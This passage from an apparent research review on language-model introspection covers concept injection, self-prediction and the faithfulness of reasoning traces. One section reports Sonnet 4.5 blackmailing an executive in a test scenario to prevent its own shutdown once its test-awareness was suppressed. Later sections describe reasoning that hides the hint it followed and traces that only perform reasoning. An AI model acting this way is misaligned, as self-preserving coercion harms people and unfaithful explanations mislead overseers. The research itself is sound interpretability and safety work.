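They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item by changing either the J-space part or the remainder, at the same strength. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they changed the J-space part and in 5 per cent when they changed the remainder. The effect of changing the remainder vanished when they held the concept's J-space directions at their normal values, so later layers must have been converting some of the remainder into the reportable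 form.

Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on the model's output, so it isn't surprising that they were better at changing which word the model produced. A test with two-step questions is more informative because the swapped concept was an unspoken step towards the answer, not the answer itself. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also held the J-space part fixed. At least for questions like these, the model seems to reason largely with the same representations it can report.

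### Counting characters without reporting the count

Other tasks do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

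The direction for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks, but it affected only the answers that required naming the language or looking something up. The swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model could still have used them to continue in Spanish.

A second experiment used passages broken into lines of similar length. When the model continued a passage, it started new lines at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length in characters. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers became active at 20 positions and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of that number, numbers became active at still more positions and the model answered "F".

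Exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed these answers to "65" and "S" but did not move the line breaks. Across 11 passages, the count consistently guided the line breaks without entering the J-space, and entered it when answering the question required a number. The evidence that the model had a count is that it broke the lines in the right place. The failure of the swap to move them adds little, because the J-space held hardly any numbers to exchange during the continuation.

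The model's ability to explain its behaviour may depend on when the question is asked. In a related test, the researchers put the question before the passage. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never became active in the J-space. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" became active at three positions while the model read the same text. A question like "Why did you start a new line there?" comes after the model has processed the passage, so the model would have to convert the stored count into a reportable form at the later positions, using whatever layers remain.

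### Reportable but left unsaid

A model may also fail to mention something that is already in the J-space. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately after the prefilled choice, the token "BUT" was strongly active, much more than when they prefilled the preferred option. Yet the model argued for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases. This resembles P.S. defending the shovel, except that the choice came from the researchers and not from a hidden state in the model.

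In another experiment, a state in the J-space did affect the model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could try to prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted this in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them its reasoning stated that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. This recognition may also have influenced some of the normal runs in which the reasoning never mentioned a test, but the overall rates don't identify which ones.

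### The comparison with blindsight

People with blindsight have damage to the brain's visual system and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess where an object is with better-than-chance accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the line breaks, where a count guides the model but isn't in the form that the model reports from. The comparison fits the model's behaviour during the continuation. But the count entered the J-space when the question required it, whereas rewording a question doesn't make a person with blindsight see the object.

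The researchers also say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules with specific functions. In P.S., one hemisphere received the snow scene and the other controlled speech. In the model, the two parts of a concept lie in the same vector, which all the layers above can read.

One of their experiments did interfere with the route itself, by switching off the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle layers that did most to carry J-space content from one position to another. The model then reported injected concepts in 9 per cent of trials, down from 54 per cent. Its most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2 per cent when they switched off the same number of random heads. Slight damage can therefore remove much of this ability to report while leaving most text prediction intact.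 The experiment created a disconnection, but an undamaged model still has those heads, so the result isn't evidence that a disconnection is normally there.

### A copy that the model uses for some questions only

A model may also hold the same fact in two forms and use each to answer different questions. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied how Qwen3-32B processes lists of people such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." At the tokens about Bob, a probe could read Bob's trait and, less reliably, Alice's. The model stored the two traits along nearly unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

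Experiments with activation patching and steering tested what the model used the copy of Alice at Bob's tokens for. Changing the copy affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" Altering it so that the person before Bob seemed uncool made the model more likely to say that two neighbours in the list had opposite traits. But changing the copy had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall person was called. To answer those questions, the model used the tokens about Alice herself.

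Bogdan and Lindsey also liken this to blindsight, but warn against treating the model too much like a person. When they altered the prior-entity slot and asked the model to recite the list, it gave the original traits. The altered state could thus push the model towards reporting a conflict that was absent from its own recital. Asking the model which two people conflicted would then be a good test for confabulation, because it would have to find a conflict in a list that contained none.

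Without steering, the limit on the copy usually does no harm, because the model can find Alice's trait where the text first gives it. The limit may matter in sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", which make a model more likely to attach two people to one word. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepared what in these sentences, although most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got the combined sentences right too, so Qwen's difficulty is not due to a limit of transformers in general.

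### Yes-or-no reports at chance

The count and the prior-entity slot arise in normal processing. Researchers can also create a state themselves, which makes it easier to measure what the model fails to report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Ferrara also ran matched controls without altering anything.

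The main measure was again the AUC, which was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every run that Ferrara could score, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after an alteration, and separated altered runs from control runs with an AUC of 0.647. A disturbance that made the model less certain about everything could have this effect, so lower confidence need not mean that the model had identified a change.

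The models' activations contained much clearer evidence. At the altered layer, a probe distinguished altered from control runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75 per cent in a Mistral model. In later layers, probes made no errors on 48 test examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned Qwen to report such alterations. On 100 alterations not used in training and 100 control runs, the fine-tuned model made no errors. He concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the report.

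Ferrara's conclusion holds for the question he asked, but the models might have used the information if he had asked a different one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model became far more likely to report an injection when the prompt included the right document. Ferrara's models always wrote their most likely token, so they would still have answered "no" if the probability of "yes" had risen from 1 to 30 per cent. His alterations also contained no concept for the models to name, so the models could report only that something had changed.

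### Injected pain states

A later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), used a named state, "pain", that has a large effect on behaviour. The state is a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. "Pain" here is a label for the direction and does not imply that the models feel anything.

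Adding the pain direction changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with a direction for sadness. The pain direction also made words such as "guilty" and "worthless" common in the models' completions of "I feel:".

To test whether the models could report the state, Ferrara added the direction while they read and answered a neutral task. In a new turn, he asked them what had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. In one version, the direction remained in the stored states of the task and answer. In the other, the model read the same text without it. If the reports depended on the stored state, they should differ between the two versions.

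The models hardly ever named pain. The smaller ones, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, never did so in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, Llama 3.1 8B named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the stored state and in 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B named it in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question and the report raised the rate to at most 1.9 per cent at about the strength used in the original work.

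The label "pain" may account for some of this. It may be a poor name for what the direction does to a model, since none of the 160 completions of "I feel:" contained a word for physical pain. But the label cannot explain why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B said in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed. An unaltered model could also identify the emotion in the altered answers when it read them as another writer's text. The models that had written those answers did not use the evidence in the text when asked about themselves.

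Ferrara traced the information to the last layer, at the position where the report began. A probe there could still identify the injected state with 99.5 per cent accuracy in Llama and 84 per cent in the smaller Qwen model. Adding the pain direction at that position did not make the model answer "pain" either. So the information was present where the model produced its report, but the model did not turn it into the matching word.

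Ferrara changed this with a small amount of training, fine-tuning the attention weights of the smaller models on 80 tasks. The text was the same in every condition, so only the internal state could supply the right answer. On 40 new tasks, the models identified the state every time. They may therefore have failed to report it earlier because their attention heads did not attend to it.

### Training a model to report its own states

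*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) trains models to report states that occur in normal use. Proprioception is the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking. Geiping compares this ability to proprioception rather than introspection because researchers can check the reports against a known answer.

In one task, a mixture-of-experts model has to say which expert a particular layer ranked highest for a certain word. With 256 experts in a layer, the model is unlikely to guess correctly. In other tasks, the model has to report how uncertain it was about the next token, or which token it ranked third. A model with this ability could report that "Houston" had ranked second to "Austin". Geiping found that models learned such tasks quickly and without losing other abilities.

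The training labels have to come from the model's current states, because every weight update can change those states. If the labels came from an older version, the model could learn only to guess them from the text. Even with current labels, a right answer does not prove that the model read the stored state. It might process the quoted word again and work out which expert that would involve, and Geiping's definition doesn't require a particular method. An investigator could test this by sending a word to a different expert and seeing whether the report changes to match.

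Training might also create an ability that applies only to the states it covered. When Ferrara trained models to report some injected states and tested them on others, the models mostly reported "nothing" or gave the label of a similar state from training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, make a related point about models that can say which sentence an experimenter has altered. In OLMo 3 32B, a simple probe could locate the sentence with 98.3 per cent accuracy after 8.4 billion tokens of training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. A model this early in training may struggle with any question. But because a simple probe could already find the answer, a model that later learns to report it need not have gained wider access to its own computation.

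Singh and colleagues add that it is unsurprising if a model learns to describe its own states better than another model can, since it already works in the format those states are in. They attribute this to the architecture and do not take it as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. But a shared format is not enough for the model to report a state, because most of a concept vector lies outside the J-space and has little effect on which word the model names.

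### Whether the missing information is disconnected

The line count and the pain direction come close to meeting the first two conditions taken from P.S.'s case: the model represents some information, and that information affects what the model does. The last condition, that the model gives a reason anyway, is mostly untested because the researchers asked for a number, a name or a choice from a list. A model that says that nothing has changed is more like T.J., who denied feeling anything in her left hand, than like P.S., who explained his choice of a shovel by saying it was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

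The comparison with a split brain fails because the model still has a path from the information to its report. When a different question makes the model report the length of a line, the same weights carry that information into words. Training changes the weights but not the network's connections, so its success shows that the connections were sufficient, even if the original weights didn't use them. No rewording could have brought the snow scene to P.S.'s left hemisphere, and practice cannot make cut fibres carry signals, although a patient may learn to work around them. The models' failures are functional disconnections, which can depend on the wording of the question and on what the model has learned.

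Some processing may never become reportable. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict in advance which computations will use the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass it if training reinforced the behaviour enough to make it automatic. The lens could also miss a concept that has no single-token name. When training a model to report its own states, researchers can reward correct reports only of states they already know how to measure. They could not have rewarded correct reports of the lookup features for 36 + 59 before anyone had identified those features.

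This is a good reason not to assume that the right question will always reveal the cause. But people with an intact callosum also have processing they cannot report, such as how their visual system finds the edges of an object. The case for something closer to P.S.'s condition would be stronger if a state kept steering a model's answers even though no wording of the question and no attempt at training got the model to report it. None of these experiments has found such a state.

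## Testing whether the transcript alone would produce the explanation

When a language model explains an answer, the answer is already in its context, so the model can infer a plausible reason from the text, as any reader could. P.S.'s left hemisphere inferred a reason in much the same way when it saw his hand pointing at a shovel.

The model can also read its stored states, which an outside reader cannot, and concept injection experiments have shown that some models do so when researchers plant a concept in them. It is less clear whether this access contributes anything to a model's ordinary statements about itself. Researchers test this by checking whether a model describes itself more accurately than another model describes it from the same text.

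### Comparing the model with an outside reader

Suppose investigators know that a remark about a garden led model A to choose green as its favourite colour. They ask A for its reason, then give the same conversation to model B and ask why A chose green. If A mentions the garden in 30 of 50 explanations and B in only 10, A may be using information that is not in the text, or it may be better at explaining choices in general. The investigators can check by swapping the roles. If each model does better on its own choices, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

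B has to be a different model. Rerunning the exact conversation through A would rebuild the same stored states, so A would have more than the transcript to work from.

Equal scores are harder to interpret. If the garden is the obvious reason from the conversation, both models' explanations will include it, even if A's came from its stored states and B's came from the text. The comparison is informative only when the text does not make the cause obvious.

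Most studies have asked models to predict their own behaviour, because predictions are easier to check than explanations. The model usually makes the prediction in one conversation and shows the behaviour in another, so it cannot read any states stored during the behaviour. Any advantage it has over an outsider must come from its weights, which may let it work out what it would do. A model explaining an earlier answer could use the same ability by processing the question again.

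### Training models to predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave models a prompt and asked about a property of the answer they would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to reply without a reasoning trace. Each model first trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, while a second model trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The researchers then tested both on sets of prompts that they had kept out of the training:

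| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so general ability does not explain this result. More examples did not eliminate the difference, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers levelled off at 35.2 per cent.

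The predictions also changed when the model's behaviour changed. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its answers to other prompts. Its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent, although this training included no predictions.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answers. A model asked for the second character of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount" would first compute "Fuji" internally and then extract the "u". This is a two-step question like the one about Dallas, and a model can do only a limited number of steps in one forward pass. That would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a film review or a story they would write.

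The advantage also disappeared when the question was whether Llama would change an answer if the user replied "Are you sure?", which matters more for explanations. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time about itself, and GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time about Llama. So if a model gave way to pressure from a user, its own account of what happened may be no better than an outsider's.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

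An outsider may do worse only because it is a different kind of model. Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data, so each might predict the other badly even if neither had special access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) addressed this by including almost identical models. Its 21 open models ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and some were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

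They measured each model's preference between two sentences directly, from the probabilities that it gave them:

Δdirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences:

Δasked = log *P*("1") − log *P*("2")

The study correlated each model's Δasked with its own Δdirect and with every other model's Δdirect. If a model had special access to its own preferences, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's.

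They found no such advantage. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, the replies matched the model's own probabilities no better than another model's. The result was the same when they asked which of two words better continued a text, including texts of random words, which have no correct continuation that could have made the models agree.

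These findings conflict less with those of Binder and colleagues than they seem to. Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability to do so before training. Only GPT-4o did better than guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. Training may therefore create an ability that models otherwise lack. But Binder and colleagues did not test a nearly identical model, so it is unclear how much of the models' advantage in predicting themselves was due to similarity.

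The questions that Song and colleagues used also have a weakness. They ask which sentence is better English, and a model could answer that correctly from what it has learned about grammar rules, without using the probabilities it assigns to the sentences.

*Me, Myself, and π* reports that, without special training, models on average scored better on their own behaviour than other models did (*p* = 0.021). The 796 test items included predicting the tenth word of a reply and identifying which of several similar questions had produced a given text. But the study did not control for similarity, so the objection from Song and colleagues also applies to it.

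In the task on ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would decide after reasoning were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate choices were. Qwen3-32B showed a similar effect, and asking it for a prediction made it spread its attention over more of the prompt in one layer. Copying this attention pattern into a run without the request produced 23.9 per cent of the shift in the model's preference. The study conjectures that the wider attention makes the model analyse the dilemma more broadly. If so, the model may have predicted better because it processed the dilemma more thoroughly, which would help an outsider too.

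### Descriptions that fit any AI assistant

A model may also describe itself accurately because most AI assistants behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine sets of behavioural tests, on topics such as demographic bias and lying under pressure. One set measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The models then had to estimate these rates.

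The twelve models included versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. The researchers scored each set of estimates by its correlation with the model's actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Source of the estimates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with some of its own past results | 0.19 |
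| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, with the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models on themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |

The comparison in the last row is slightly unfair because averaging several models' estimates removes some of their individual errors. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's estimates with every model's behaviour. The estimates correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others, so they contained almost no information specific to the model that made them.

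Some of the tests left little to add. If *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share of the variation that is specific to the model is roughly

1 − (*r* / *c*)²

This figure was only about 0.04 for accuracy on different subjects, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. It was as high as 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. Self-estimates were also poor on those tests, although the models received only the opening of each task.

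When models had only a description of the test, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence about that model, and probably too favourable.

These results concern general tendencies, which may be harder to report than the cause of a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one reply is represented in the forward pass that produces it, but that no single pass represents how often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations. They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour, so some of their new descriptions matched how they had behaved before training.

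### When a report and a decision share a cause

A model's report may be right for the wrong reason even if no outsider could have made it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore looked for evidence that a model's reports and decisions come from the same internal source.

They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One item might ask which of two washing machines Gregor Samsa would prefer, given their price, noise and three other attributes. Each character had a hidden weight *p*ᵢ for each attribute, and the right choice was the item with the higher score:

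*U*(*x*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data contained the choices but never the weights. The researchers had drawn the weights at random so that the model could not infer them from common sense. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to report its preferences without any training on reports, though long after it had learned to act on them.

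The researchers then used a small set of extra weights to add a new character to each of these two versions of the model. They repeated this for 32 characters and estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. In the models that reported accurately, the parts that mattered for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. The reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. The choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

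To confirm that the same parts did both tasks, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect.

This difference between layers resembles the rule that a stored state is available only at the same layer or higher. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can report its preferences only if they arise early enough for later layers to put them into words. Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, support this. It reported its preferences badly when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

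The method separates groups of models better than individual models, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but do not come from the process they describe. P.S. would have been a correct confabulator if he had guessed that the shovel was for snow.

### A false explanation without a cut

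Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a model can give a false explanation even when no path is missing. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model used parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. On the first path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

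The model's explanation about carrying the 1 is close to the truth in one respect, because one path did combine the 6 and the 9. But the paths the researchers traced include no carrying, and the explanation leaves out the estimate.

Anthropic suggests that this happened because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which describe the method taught in schools. For the addition itself, training rewarded only the right answer, so the model developed its own method. The training text didn't describe that method, because people don't add using a transformer's features.

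The explanation about carrying doesn't require access to the model's stored states. Another model that read "36 + 59" and "95" would probably write the same explanation, so comparing the two would show no advantage for the model that gave the answer.

This case meets all but one of the four conditions taken from P.S. The exception is the missing path, since later tokens could attend to the positions where the model computed the sum. One could call this a functional disconnection if the information had no effect on the explanation. But it would not be the loss of a working connection, because training had probably never taught the model to turn those features into a description.

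A model can therefore produce a false explanation whenever its context contains an answer and its training data contains the reasons people usually give for such answers. Removing the path to the real cause need not change that explanation. A model that has lost access to the cause may also infer it correctly from the text. So whether an explanation is true is poor evidence of whether a path was missing.

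### Reasoning written before the answer

P.S. gave his reason after he pointed, but a model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so text that seems to explain the answer can also help cause it. In a comparable experiment, P.S. would have talked through his choice aloud before pointing, so that his words could influence his left hand, as in cross-cueing.

Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. In its trace, it calculates that the third side is 13, then adds the three sides to get 30. If someone changes the 13 to 14 and the model then answers 31, the answer depended on that line. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires the steps of a faithful explanation to affect the answer in this way. It also requires that the answer depend on the reasoning given and not on some hidden factor, and that the text disclose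 every critical cause.

Models do not always use what they have written. The same paper describes a trace that gives the long side of such a triangle as 16 instead of 13, and later adds 13 without mentioning the correction. The model reached the right answer, but a person who followed its written steps would not have.

### Settling on an answer early

If the model has already settled on an answer, the rest of its trace may explain that answer without affecting it. Researchers can test this by stopping the trace partway and making the model answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this before the first sentence and after every sentence in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of queries, averaged over several kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

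Some of these tasks needed little reasoning. When the models chose which software tool to use, their answers hardly ever changed, which lowers the average. Multiple-choice answers changed in about half of cases. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models also switched to another answer and soon switched back about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues filtered out these brief switches by counting a new answer only if it lasted for several sentences.

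The text after the last change of answer still had some effect. Stopping the trace early with simple rules saved about 500 tokens per query but lowered accuracy by 2 per cent, partly because such rules cannot predict whether the answer will change again. A stable answer may also depend on reasoning that this test cannot detect, since a model stopped early can give the same answer with low or high confidence.

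*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model's states revealed with what its text had revealed so far, using the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's states, and another language model to judge from the trace alone whether the model had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start of the trace, long before the text gave it away. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the two improved:

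| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A figure near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became readable inside the model. DeepSeek-R1's traces therefore seem to have helped it reach its answers on the hard questions, but GPT-OSS showed a considerable gap even on those questions.

Boppana and colleagues stopped the models when the probe was confident, which cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. This is better evidence that a model has settled on an answer than the probe's success alone, which does not prove it. They also found that phrases in which a model backtracks or announces a sudden realisation appeared almost only in replies where the probe's prediction had shifted a lot. Such phrases are therefore not always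 for show, although they did not consistently coincide with the shift.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked at individual steps in the reasoning traces of nine open models on seven sets of questions. They applied the model's final scoring matrix to its internal states to estimate how strongly it favoured the correct answer. For each step, they then compared whether this estimate was above a threshold with whether the text had already stated the answer. The two agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps.

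The other 38.1 per cent of the reasoning may still be accurate, because a model that works out an answer and states it only at the end will show a mismatch at every step in between. Steps where the internal estimate had stopped changing, which made up 58 per cent of the mismatches, are more telling. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so the original wording apparently contributed very little to the answer.

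Li and colleagues also found that the text and the internal estimate tended to agree less where reasoning improved accuracy more. A trace can therefore be useful without showing when the model found the answer. An early part of the trace may produce the answer while a later part only justifies it, so an investigator has to test the step that an explanation relies on. The investigator can replace that step and let the model continue with the same sampling noise to see whether the step affected what followed on that occasion.

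### When a hint shapes both the reasoning and the answer

A written step can pass this test and still leave out the main cause. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. Tracing its features showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to reach that one.

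The model did not do this when the calculation was within its abilities. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it used features for the square root of 64, as its written steps implied, and reached the correct result whatever answer the user suggested.

Models usually do not disclose such hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer inserted in the prompt about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now several generations old. The paper also cites a warning that such tests can overstate how misleading the reasoning is.

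In the cosine problem, changing the written 0.8 to 0.6 might well change the final answer to 3, which would suggest that the trace caused the answer. But the model wrote 0.8 only because the user had suggested 4. To find that out, an investigator has to change the hint and have the model generate the whole trace again.
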